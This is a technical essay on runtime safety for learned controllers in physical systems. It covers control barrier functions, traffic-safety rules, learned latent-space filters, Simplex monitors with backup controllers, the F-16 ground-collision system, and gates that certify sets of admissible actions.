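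For the car, the distance shrinks at the rate *v*, and the command *u* is the acceleration. Differentiating *h* gives

d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *u*(*T* + *v*/*b*).

Inserting this into the condition and solving for *u* gives the limit

*u* ≤ (*a h* − *v*)/(*T* + *v*/*b*).

At 20 m/s, with *b* = 6 m/s² and *a* = 1 per second, the denominator is 3.83 seconds and the limits are as follows.

| Distance to the obstacle | *h* | Highest permitted acceleration |
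|---|---|---|
| 83.3 m | 40 m | +5.2 m/s² |
| 63.3 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 53.3 m | 10 m | −2.6 m/s² |
| 43.3 m | 0 | −5.2 m/s² |

A larger *a* makes the intervention later and more abrupt. With *a* = 2 per second, a car at a steady 20 m/s would not have to brake until *h* = 10 m.

The filter then looks for the permitted command closest to the learned controller's command *u*₀:

minimise (*u* − *u*₀)² subject to −*v* − *u*(*T* + *v*/*b*) ≥ −*a h* and −*b* ≤ *u* ≤ *u*ₘₐₓ.

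This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear in *u*. With a single input, the solution is the smaller of *u*₀ and the limit. If the learned controller commands +1 m/s² at *h* = 10 m, the filter changes this to −2.6, but it leaves a command of −4 unchanged. With several inputs, such as steering and braking, *u* becomes a vector and the program finds the smallest combined change.

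The program is useful only if it has a solution. For the car it always does, because full braking makes *h* rise at *bT* = 3 m/s. But if a lorry follows closely, a second constraint might forbid braking harder than 3 m/s². At *h* = 0 the first constraint requires at least 5.2 m/s², so no command satisfies both. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, show how to calculate in advance where such conflicts can arise, though only for plants with linear dynamics. Finding a barrier function is also hard. Adhikary and Dey describe the general problem as NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

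### Traffic rules and shields

An obstacle that stands still makes the problem easy, since the envelope need not account for anyone else's decisions. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, extends the envelope to moving traffic. For two cars in one lane, with the rear car at speed *v*₁ and the front car at *v*₂, the safe distance is

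*d*ₘᵢₙ = *v*₁*T* + ½*AT*² + (*v*₁ + *AT*)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂),

or zero if this is negative. Here *b*₁ is the braking that the rear car can be relied on to apply and *b*₂ is the hardest braking expected of the front car. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, the rear car may do anything during its response time *T*, so the formula assumes the worst case, full acceleration *A*. With *A* = 3 m/s² and the earlier numbers, the safe distance to a stationary car is 48.9 m instead of 43.3 m. If the front car is also travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², the distance shrinks to 23.9 m, because the front car needs 25 m to stop as well.

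*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS for two cars, treats the rules as a control envelope. At a safe distance, a car may accelerate or brake as hard as it can. At a shorter distance, it must carry out a "proper response", which here means braking.

The guarantee in traffic differs from the one for a stationary obstacle. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes the goal as not causing an accident, which is weaker than never being in one. The proof that no collision happens also requires all traffic participants to satisfy certain responsibility principles, according to *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024). A driver who swerves into the lane at the last moment can hit a car that has followed every rule. An envelope for traffic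 therefore needs assumptions about how road users behave, and these are harder to check than a braking distance.

Shielding applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to rewards. Trial and error can do harm during training, so some researchers, as Hobbs and colleagues mention, also run the protective mechanism, the shield, at that stage. Shields often use a simplified model with a finite number of states. Suppose the road consists of cells, speed is a whole number of cells per step, and before each step the program can keep the speed or change it by one. If the vehicle is four cells from the obstacle at speed 2, raising the speed to 3 would leave it one cell away, and it would hit the obstacle on the next step because it would have to move at least two cells. The shield therefore blocks this action and lets the program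 either keep or lower the speed.

Because the model is finite, a computer can check every state in it. Engineers can also add memory to the state to enforce rules about sequences, such as keeping an outlet valve shut until the inlet valve has closed. The result is exact for the model, but it applies to the plant only if each real step ends in a cell that the model predicted.

### Conservatism, chattering and model error

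A designer who does not know when the road will be wet could always assume *b* = 3. The guarantee would then hold in the rain, but on a dry road at 20 m/s the car would have to brake 33 m earlier than necessary. Every such margin reduces the set of states in which the learned controller can work normally. Too much caution can also make the system less safe, because people switch off protective systems that intervene unnecessarily.

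Switching between the learned controller and the fallback can cause chattering. Suppose the learned controller keeps commanding acceleration near the edge of the envelope. The fallback brakes, *h* rises, control returns to the learned controller, and the car accelerates towards the edge again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this can wear out actuators and feel abrupt to passengers. One remedy is hysteresis, for example returning control only once *h* exceeds 5 m. Another is a filter that intervenes earlier and more gently. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) convert a convex safe set into a barrier function for industrial systems, with one parameter that sets how aggressively the filter intervenes. They also offer a learned approximation for use when computing time is limited, but their formal guarantee covers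 only the exact version.

An extra margin can compensate for small model errors. Suppose an unmodelled slope makes *h* fall up to 2 m/s faster than calculated. The filter then ensures only that d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*a h* − 2. With *a* = 1 per second, *h* can fall to −2 m, so adding 2 m to the required distance restores the guarantee. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues developed the general theory for such disturbances in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016).

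A wrong braking value is much worse. With *b* = 6 in the formula, the filter does not require a car at a steady 20 m/s to brake until it is 63.3 m from the obstacle. On the wet road, the car needs 66.7 m to stop even if the brakes respond at once. When the filter first intervenes, the calculated *h* is therefore still 20 m, but the collision is already inevitable.

### Harms that have no boundary in the physical state

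All these methods assume premise 1 of the transfer argument, that engineers can describe the harms as plant states to avoid. This works well for collisions, excessive pressure or an aircraft's stall, because each can be expressed as an inequality between physical quantities. Other requirements depend on what things are and how they relate. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements refer to objects and relations but sensors deliver pixels, and that the link between the two is often incomplete in open environments.

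A hospital robot that hands a patient the wrong medicine may move its arm along the same path, at the same speed and with the same force, as when it hands over the right one, so no region of positions and speeds separates the two cases. Engineers can add the drug in the gripper and the patient's prescription to the state, then define every mismatch as forbidden. But a barrier function does not help here, because the robot does not approach a mismatch gradually and there is no equivalent of a braking distance. The suitable protection is an interlock that scans the package and keeps the gripper closed unless the code matches the patient's record. Such an interlock can be small and easy to check, although it cannot detect a wrong prescription or a wrongly labelled package.

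Discourtesy is harder to define as a region of states. A car may merge into a short gap, keep the RSS distance and break no law, yet force the next driver to slow down. Whether this is rude depends on local custom, how long the others have been queuing and whether that driver had waved the car in. Engineers could define a region by forbidding any merge that makes another car brake harder than, say, 2 m/s², and could prove that the car stays out of it. But this proof would be weak evidence that the car is courteous, because hard braking is only one symptom of discourtesy.

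Even for physical harms, the state is rarely complete. For example, Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that pulls a fighter aircraft up before it hits the ground. The same manoeuvre could be disastrous during aerial refuelling, so the designers had to add a separate rule to forbid it then. Premise 1 therefore has to be checked for each harm, and the resulting guarantee covers only the harms that were checked.

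### Envelopes learned from data

Some harms, such as sweets spilling out of a bag, are easy to recognise in a photograph but hard to describe mathematically, because nobody has a practical equation for how a soft bag and its contents move. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore learned the envelope as well. They trained a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. People labelled images in which sweets had spilled, and a classifier trained on these labels replaced the margin function ℓ. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then approximated the value *V* and produced a fallback.

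The researchers first tested the method on a simulated car with three state variables, for which they could compute the exact answer. The learned fallback avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where the exact controller always succeeds. They then tested the method on a robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recorded trajectories, 150 of which showed spills during a lift. A deliberately poor controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in four runs, and only a single sweet in three of those.

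The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. The researchers suspect that the image encoder handled the new appearance but the world model mispredicted how the new bag would move. If so, the problem is the same as in the wet-road example, except that an engineer has no single parameter such as *b* to correct.

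That first filter switched to its fallback at the last moment. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, replaced the switch with a smooth correction. A plain classifier's output jumps from "safe" to "failed" at the boundary and is almost flat elsewhere, so it is little help in comparing two actions. They penalised steep changes during training and also trained the value function on actions typical of the task. In 60 trials per method on the bag-lifting task, the robot spilled in 62 per cent of trials without a filter. Both filters prevented every spill, but the robot failed to lift the bag in 62 per cent of trials with the switching filter and 20 per cent with the smooth one.

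Learned envelopes can also make the list of harms easier to change. In *AnySafe* (2025), the operator specifies the harm at run time with an example image, and the filter treats latent states as failures if their similarity to that example exceeds a calibrated threshold.

These methods relax premise 1 but make premise 4 harder to satisfy, because the envelope becomes a learned component that somebody has to assure. Neither candy-bag paper provides a formal guarantee. The problem is milder with DeepReach, a method that trains a network to approximate *V* when engineers know the dynamics but the grid would be too large. DeepReach alone gives no guarantee either, but *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* adds one by bounding the network's error and correcting the safe set to allow for it.

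### What guarantee survives

One alternative to proof is a statistical bound. Engineers collect hazardous actions not used in training, score each one's risk with the filter, and set the threshold low enough to block all but a small share of them. If new hazards come from the same distribution, the filter will miss at most about that share on average. This is a form of conformal calibration. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) used it to compare filters for a simulated ball in a maze with a block whose position changed each time, setting every threshold for a miss rate of 2 per cent.

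The filter that relied on the world model's latent state rejected 30 per cent of the safe actions, and the ball reached its goal in 39 per cent of the episodes where the goal was reachable. A filter with its own encoder, trained only on safety labels, rejected 16 per cent, and the ball reached its goal in 72 per cent, as often as with no filter. The latent state did not retain the position of the block, although the block was visible in the world model's images. The filter that relied on it still met the 2 per cent bound because most hazards came from the walls, but it missed 15 per cent of the hazards that the block caused.

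Such a bound is therefore an average that can hide a dangerous subgroup. It is also weak by the standards of safety engineering. If a controller proposes 50 hazardous actions and the misses are independent, a filter with a 2 per cent miss rate has a 64 per cent chance of letting at least one through. The bound holds only if the hazards resemble those in the calibration set. In this experiment, those came from random actions, whereas a planner selects its actions for a purpose.

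A stronger guarantee is possible if the latent state retains the information that matters for safety. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an experiment in which a robot had to lift a pan before it overheated. A filter trained only on ordinary camera images failed in 17 of 20 trials, while one also trained on infrared images never failed. Temperature hardly shows in an ordinary image, so the first filter had no good basis for placing the safety boundary.

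*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) derives the conditions under which a guarantee in the latent space carries over to the plant. The guarantee needs two safety margins. The first covers errors in the predicted latent state and works like the extra 2 m for the car on a slope. The second covers the information that the encoder discards, and equals the largest possible loss of safety between physical states with the same latent state. Engineers can tighten the threshold by the sum of the two margins if this loss is finite, but no threshold is enough if it is unlimited.

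Their example of the second case is a cart that balances a pole on a track, with an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change. They simulated two runs in which the pole moved identically, but the cart left one end of the track after 1.8 seconds in the first run and the opposite end after 9 seconds in the second. Both runs had the same latent states throughout, and the world model predicted them perfectly, so a small prediction error is not evidence that the envelope is right.

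They then trained 60 encoders for the same cart, half with the added requirement that the cart's position be recoverable from the latent state. They excluded one ordinary encoder from the comparison because it let the cart leave the track. The remaining 59 all kept the cart on the track in testing, so the tests showed no difference between the two groups. But the estimated margins allowed for a usable guarantee in 29 of the 30 encoders with the requirement and in none of the 29 without it. The estimates come from samples of the true physical state, so they can help reject a bad encoder during design but are not sufficient to certify a good one.

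## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

The Simplex architecture is the standard design for checking a safety envelope during operation. Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented it in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control software while the plant keeps running. Engineers could try a new controller on the live plant because a proven one would take over if the new one misbehaved. In "Using simplicity to control complexity" (2001), Sha argued more generally that a system can use a complex component for performance as long as a simple one can keep it safe. The complex component is now often a neural network, but the design around it has hardly changed.

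### The switching rule

A Simplex system has an advanced controller, which nobody has verified, a backup controller, which engineers have, and a decision module that connects one of the two to the actuators. In every control period, the system goes through the same steps:

1. The sensors measure the state *x* of the plant.
2. The advanced controller proposes a command *u*.
3. The decision module calculates which states the plant could reach if *u* acted for one more period.
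4. If the plant stays out of harm during that period, and the backup could still recover from wherever the period ends, *u* goes to the actuators. Otherwise the backup takes over now.

Checking that the next state is harmless is not enough, because plants have inertia and by then it may be too late to avoid a later unsafe state, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*.

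Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, state the rule exactly. In the notation of the transfer argument, *H* is the set of harmful states and *E* the safety envelope. Let *R*(*x*, *u*) be all the states the plant could pass through during the period, and *R*ₑₙ𝒹(*x*, *u*) those in which it could end. The decision module may accept *u* only if

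*R*(*x*, *u*) ∩ *H* = ∅ and *R*ₑₙ𝒹(*x*, *u*) ⊆ *E*.

This rule keeps the plant in *E*, so the proof from the transfer argument applies however bad the advanced controller is. Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA checked a proof of this kind by computer in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*. In their braking example, they assume nothing about the advanced controller except a limit on how hard it can accelerate the vehicle.

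### The time budget

The car in the envelope example had a response time *T* of half a second. In a Simplex system, *T* is the sum of several delays. For example, the distance measurement may be 0.1 seconds old, the next check may be 0.1 seconds away, the calculation may take 0.05 seconds, and the brakes may need 0.25 seconds to build up force. Each figure has to be the worst case, because the car may cross the edge of its envelope just after a check.

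The advanced controller may also accelerate until the brakes respond, as the RSS formula assumes. If the monitor ran only every half second, *T* would rise to 0.9 seconds, and the safe distance to a stationary obstacle would increase from 48.9 to 62.2 metres. A slow monitor therefore shrinks the set of states in which the learned controller may act.

Slagel and colleagues' example shows the same effect. A vehicle starts from rest and must stop before a line in front of a wall, with the same limit on its acceleration and braking. If the decision module checked continuously, the vehicle could accelerate for half the distance. If the line is 100 metres away, the limit is 2 m/s² and checks take place once a second, the backup has to take over at 36.9 metres instead of 50, because the vehicle could cover the other 13.1 metres before the next check. The researchers discovered the maximum time between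 checks only while working on the proof.

### Giving control back

The backup usually performs worse than the advanced controller, so the system also needs a rule for handing control back. This rule can be simple because the decision module checks the advanced controller's first command after the return like any other. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, also by Slagel and colleagues, requires only that the plant be back in a state where the advanced controller is allowed to act.

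One of their examples is a drone that meets another aircraft head-on in a street between tall buildings. The backup moves the drone sideways while it continues forwards, and returns control once the other aircraft is a set distance behind. Suppose the two must stay 50 metres apart, each flies at up to 15 m/s, and the drone can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s². The drone needs five seconds to move 50 metres aside, during which the gap closes by up to 150 metres. The backup therefore has to take over when the two are 200 metres apart, or 215 metres if the distance is checked only every half second.

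As a rule of thumb, Damare and colleagues take control back from the backup when the envelope function *h* is large enough to stay positive for at least *m* more periods at its current rate of change. In their tests, the backup stayed in control for an average of 7 or 8 periods with *m* = 2, and 16 to 19 with *m* = 4. A poor choice of *m* can cause chattering but not harm, provided the switching rule is right.

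### Verifying the plan instead of the backup

The original design needs a backup controller that engineers have verified in advance for every state in the envelope, which is hard to do for nonlinear plants. Black-Box Simplex, by Mehmood and colleagues, drops this requirement, and its decision module checks one specific plan at a time.

The system starts with a stored plan that is known to be safe indefinitely, such as flying in a circle. In each period, the advanced controller proposes a command, and the backup controller extends it into a complete plan that begins with that command. The decision module simulates the plan to its end. If the plan is safe throughout and ends in a condition that can continue indefinitely, the new plan replaces the stored one and the plant executes its first command. If it fails the check, or the check takes too long, the plant executes the next command of the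 stored plan. A safe plan is therefore always available, even if both controllers are wrong. This guarantee depends on the decision module, its model of the plant, and the initial plan.

The researchers tested the design on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The advanced controller was an ordinary autopilot, and the learned component was the backup, a set of neural networks that recommend turns to avoid a collision. The networks are a compressed version of a system that engineers had mostly analysed for two aircraft. When three aircraft relied on the networks alone, two passed within 175 feet of each other. With a required separation of 1,500 feet, Black-Box Simplex kept three aircraft at least 1,602 feet apart and 15 aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

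The drawback is computing time. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. At that speed, simulating a 20-second plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take more than five seconds, but the system chose a new command every two seconds. Time-outs would not make the system unsafe, but they would keep the advanced controller from flying the aircraft for much of the flight.

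### Deriving the switching condition

Damare and colleagues keep a verified backup and make the check cheaper. Their starting point is a barrier certificate, a function *h* that is negative in harmful states and that the backup provably keeps from becoming negative. Instead of calculating every state the plant could reach, the decision module estimates *h* one period η ahead from its current value and its rates of change:

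*ĥ* = *h* + η *h*′ + η² *h*″/2 + …

The decision module then subtracts λ, the largest error the estimate *ĥ* can have, and switches if *ĥ* − λ ≤ 0. The error bound holds only within the plant's normal operating limits, so the module also switches if the plant could leave them during the period. Engineers can derive both conditions automatically once they have *h* and a model of the plant.

The test case was a detailed simulation of a microgrid, a small local power network. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controlled the voltage from solar panels, and that voltage had to stay within 3 per cent of its target. The backup was a conventional controller. In the simplest configuration, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 68 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 for the backup. The neural network never triggered a switch to the backup in 100 ordinary runs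 of each configuration.

To find out whether the condition was too cautious, the researchers replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. The switch came about three control periods, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded its limit. They also searched 100,000 starting states for any where the network makes a dangerous mistake, and found 8, 6 and 5 in the three configurations. The network alone exceeded the voltage limit from all 19 of these states, but never did so with the decision module in place.

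This result shows why testing is a poor substitute for a monitor. Tests can easily miss a failure that occurs in fewer than one state in 10,000, and an attacker can search for it. But the grid was actually in those states, so the decision module had correct information. An attacker who falsified the sensor readings could mislead both the decision module and the network.

The proof also requires an accurate model. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* describes a later version that works with an approximate model if engineers can bound its error.

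### Choosing among several backups

With a single backup controller, designers often have to compromise, because a cautious controller may recover from more states but take longer. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues therefore let the decision module choose among several backups. The module accepts a command if at least one backup could recover afterwards, and it can switch to a faster backup during a recovery.

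The researchers' system was a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. One backup controller drove it at 1 m/s and the other at 1.5 m/s. Before operation, the researchers calculated the positions and headings from which each backup could recover, separately for different ranges of path curvature. During operation, the decision module used only the results for the ranges that matched the path ahead, which gave a larger envelope than one that had to cover every bend.

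They first ran 1,000 simulations per setup, using the equations from their proof and injecting a fault that reversed the steering. A look-ahead of one control period, 0.05 seconds, was enough to keep the robot within its limit every time. Using both backups let the main controller stray slightly farther from the path before the switch, an average of 0.44 metres compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with each backup alone.

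On the real robot, the same look-ahead failed badly. The table gives the largest deviation from circular paths of three different curvatures.

| Look-ahead | Slower backup only | Faster backup only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The equations left out wheel slip, actuator delays and acceleration limits, so the time budget was too small. The researchers found a sufficient look-ahead by trial, so the guarantee on the real robot rests on tests and no longer on the proof. At half a second, the combined backups were also less safe than either alone, with three violations in 43 interventions. These happened when the system switched directly to the faster backup.

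Finally, the researchers let a neural network trained on recordings of a human driver control the robot, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs on an urban track, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres, and the backup intervened about once per run. Three runs are very little evidence about safety, but they show that the monitor left the network in control most of the time. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, which fits within the 50-millisecond control period. The maximum is almost 150 times the mean, so a time allowance based on the average would have been far too short.

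### A monitor for fighter pilots

The monitor with the best service record has no learned component and protects aircraft from human error. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness within seconds in a tight turn as blood drains from the head, and they can also become disoriented or fixate on a target. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities occur when a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground.

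The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts where a recovery manoeuvre would take the aircraft and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the ground gets too close, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up. Once the aircraft is safe, the pilot can take back the controls, as FliegerWeb's *Auto-GCAS für F-35* describes.

Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would not tolerate a system that pulled up on every low pass. Auto GCAS's designers therefore ranked avoiding harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions. The system waits until the last moment at which its recovery manoeuvre still works, by which time a pilot in control would normally have pulled up. The pilot can also override it, according to Defence Blog. Waiting this long leaves little margin for error, so the map, the measured position and the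 model of the manoeuvre all have to be accurate.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the US Air Force began installing it in September 2014 and that it saved two pilots within four months. Popular Science describes a case over Nevada in which it took over at about 2,600 feet (800 metres) after the pilot had passed out. Each such case is convincing, because an unconscious pilot cannot pull up. But the count leaves out the times the system acted needlessly or failed to act, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The laboratory's figure of 98 per cent is an estimate of the share of these crashes that Auto GCAS can prevent.

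Auto GCAS also depends on other equipment, because a monitor needs both good information and control of the actuators. After Taiwan lost an F-16V in January 2026, a former instructor pilot warned in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) against blaming the crash on the absence of Auto GCAS. The system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it could not have worked if that computer had failed. Taiwan had 139 older jets without the system, and Chin (2026) reports in *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems* that fitting it is slow, partly because the aircraft's basic design is analogue.

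The US Navy is also adopting Auto GCAS, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. In principle, a neural network could replace the pilot without any change to the monitor. However, avoiding the ground is an unusually favourable problem for a monitor because the ground does not move and engineers can map it in advance.

### A neural network on the taxiway

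Collins Aerospace applied the same principle to a learned component in 2020. A neural network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and the aircraft steered by this estimate. The monitors had to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it unnecessarily, because an aircraft stopped on a runway is itself a hazard.

Cofer describes three monitors that estimate the same distance without the network. The preferred one uses satellite navigation, the second finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third calculates the position from measured accelerations. A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then commands normal speed, a slower speed or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve. The engineers generated the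 selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that both are correct.

To provoke errors, *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) trained one network only on morning images and used it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and used it at noon. The monitors intervened, and the paper reports that the architecture maintained safety despite the defects in the network. The tests show that the design can work, but a few staged failures are not enough to estimate a failure rate.

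The monitors are not completely independent of one another either. The image-processing monitor corrects the satellite-based position, and the acceleration-based monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two, so an error in one can spread to another. More importantly, the design works because several simpler instruments can measure the distance to a centreline, so it would not extend to tasks such as recognising a cyclist, which none of them can do.

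### Monitored end-to-end driving

This limits how far the pattern applies to cars in which one large network turns camera images into a driving path. Nvidia runs a conventional driving stack in parallel with its end-to-end network, and Waymo uses an onboard validation layer to check the paths its learned planner generates. Both resemble Simplex, because a separate component can reject the network's output.

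The Simplex guarantee requires that the backup can recover from every state in which the check lets the network continue. In traffic, this depends on where the other road users are. If the conventional stack or the validation layer gets that information from a learned detector, engineers have to assure that detector too, and premise 4 fails if the main planner relies on the same one. A check of this kind is still useful because it can catch a path that leaves the road or runs into a car that the system has detected, but it covers only some of the possible errors.

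### How a monitor changes the learner

The proof holds for any advanced controller, but the monitor can affect how a learned one behaves. If a monitor corrects a reinforcement-learning agent's dangerous actions during training, the agent is not trained on the harm those actions would have caused.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) investigated whether agents learn to rely on a runtime monitor during training. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, using different learning algorithms, monitors and ways of handling an intervention. They then tested every agent with the monitor on and off, because an agent that had learned to rely on the monitor would do much worse without it.

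Agents did sometimes become dependent. The table shows success rates for one algorithm with a monitor that simulates the backup before each decision. Some of these agents received a small penalty for each intervention during training.

| Task | No penalty, monitor on | No penalty, monitor off | Penalty, monitor on | Penalty, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
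| Docking in 2D | 92% | 34% | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | 50% | 44% | 89% | 92% |

Without a penalty, the training data pair the agent's own command with the result of the monitor's corrected command. An agent that approaches the other spacecraft much too fast may dock successfully and collect the reward because the monitor slowed it down. Recording the corrected command instead did not reliably solve the problem. Penalties made dependence on the monitor less likely, but in two dimensions some agents still became dependent. Agents with identical settings differed because of the random numbers used in training, so a developer cannot predict dependence from the settings alone.

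Of the monitor types, those that switched at the last moment, at the edge of a precomputed envelope, produced the best agents. Filters that continually corrected the agent left it less room to explore. The most consistent method overall was to train without a monitor and penalise every violation of a safety limit, but this is acceptable only in a simulator, where a crash does no damage.

Dependence does not invalidate the Simplex proof as long as the monitor is on, but it makes the system rely on its fallback more often. In an extreme case, the backup is in control most of the time. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes agents that normally choose both a command and how long to hold it. With the timing fixed in the pendulum task, the monitor overrode the agent in 80.6 per cent of steps. A safety record from such a system would provide little evidence about the learned controller.

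Interventions can also be useful training data. Damare and colleagues retrained their microgrid network while the backup was in control, starting from the states in which the network had failed. With *m* = 2, the retrained network still failed from some of those states, but it no longer failed from any when the backup kept control for longer (*m* = 3 or 4). Because the network was tested on the same states used to retrain it, this is weak evidence that it would avoid new mistakes. A developer who retrains a network in service would have to repeat Hamilton and colleagues' comparison, in a simulator with the monitor off, to find out whether the new version depends more on its backup.

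## What a monitor can know from its sensors

The F-16's monitor used a terrain map and the microgrid's used a voltage measurement, and each showed, within known limits, how close the plant was to harm. Premise 3 requires every monitor to detect in time that the plant needs the fallback. Whether a monitor can do so depends largely on what it must measure.

### Measuring a quantity and recognising an object

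A barometric altimeter measures air pressure and converts it into altitude with a known formula. Engineers can test the instrument against a reference, state its largest error and allow for that error in the safety envelope. If the reading can be 20 metres too high, the monitor intervenes at a reading 20 metres higher. Such instruments can fail, as the speed probes of Air France 447 did when they iced up, but engineers know most of the ways they fail.

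Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that conventional monitors work well where engineers can measure the state of the system and its surroundings and write the hazards down as rules. For complex vision tasks, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image, they see no straightforward alternative to neural networks, so the monitor has no independent measurement to compare with the network's output. Rules about the network's internal values help little, because nobody can say what the activity of one neuron means for the safety of an aircraft.

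A monitor that has to recognise pedestrians tends to need a trained network of its own, with the same weaknesses as the one it supervises. Among these weaknesses, the National Academies list gaps in the training data, more mistakes in rare situations than in common ones, and reliance on clues that only happen to accompany the right answer. For example, one system relied on snow in the background to distinguish bears from dogs. They conclude that learned perception will never be perfect. The monitor therefore has an error rate, which the proof behind the transfer argument did not account for.

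### Why retries defeat a check on single actions

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how such errors affect the guarantee. It treats the monitor as a gate between the learned controller and the actuators. The gate admits or refuses each action the controller proposes.

Suppose the gate tests each proposal separately and wrongly admits 5 per cent of the unsafe ones. A planner that has a proposal refused usually tries another. If all its proposals are unsafe and the test errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through in *k* tries is

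1 − (1 − 0.05)*ᵏ*,

which is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50. The planner does not have to be trying to defeat the gate. Many planners generate dozens of candidates as a matter of routine and execute the first one that passes.

The probability of at least one error over repeated tries depends on how the errors are related. If the test always fails on the same occasions, the probability stays at 0.05 however many tries are made. If no two errors ever coincide, it reaches 0.50 after 10 tries and 1 after 20. A developer who has measured an error rate of 5 per cent per proposal therefore knows very little about the error rate of the gate in use.

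### Certifying the whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to calculate the whole set of admissible actions at once, independently of what the controller proposes. They call an action viable if it keeps the plant safe now and leaves the fallback able to keep it safe afterwards, a condition much like the Simplex switching rule. The gate's set is sound if every action in it is viable.

If the set is sound, the controller can choose any action in it, after any number of retries, without doing harm. If the set contains even one action that is not viable, the worst possible controller would choose it. The probability that this controller gets a non-viable action past the monitor therefore equals the probability that the set is unsound.

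The car from the envelope example travels at 20 m/s, and its sensor measures the obstacle at 56.3 metres, with an error of at most 3 metres. At the nearest possible distance, 53.3 metres, the safety filter requires braking of at least 2.6 m/s². At the farthest, 59.3 metres, 1.0 m/s² would be enough. The gate admits only commands that are acceptable at every distance in the range, so the car has to brake at 2.6 m/s² or harder. The gate rejects any gentler command, however many the planner proposes. It can be wrong only if the true distance lies outside the range, and the chance of that does not grow with the number of proposals.

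The safety bound no longer depends on the learned controller under three conditions:

1. The controller can reach the actuators only through the gate, and the fallback starts whenever a proposal lies outside the set. Nothing the controller reports may enlarge the set. A rule that waives the check for proposals with high confidence would break this condition.
2. The probability that the set is unsound has a known limit at every step, whatever the controller has done before.
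3. Engineers have shown in advance that viable actions and the fallback keep the plant out of harm, except with a small probability η, however often the fallback starts.

The probability of harm during the whole run is then at most

Γ + Σ ε*ₜ* + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state ever leaves the gate's range of possible states, and ε*ₜ* is the probability that the calculation at step *t* admits an action that is not viable throughout that range. If the calculation is correct and uses no random sampling, every ε*ₜ* is zero and only Γ + η remains. A manufacturer can then replace the controller mid-run, even with one designed to cause harm, without raising the bound. A poor controller only makes the fallback start more often. The classic Simplex design is the special case with one proposal per step and exact knowledge of the state, so Γ is also zero.

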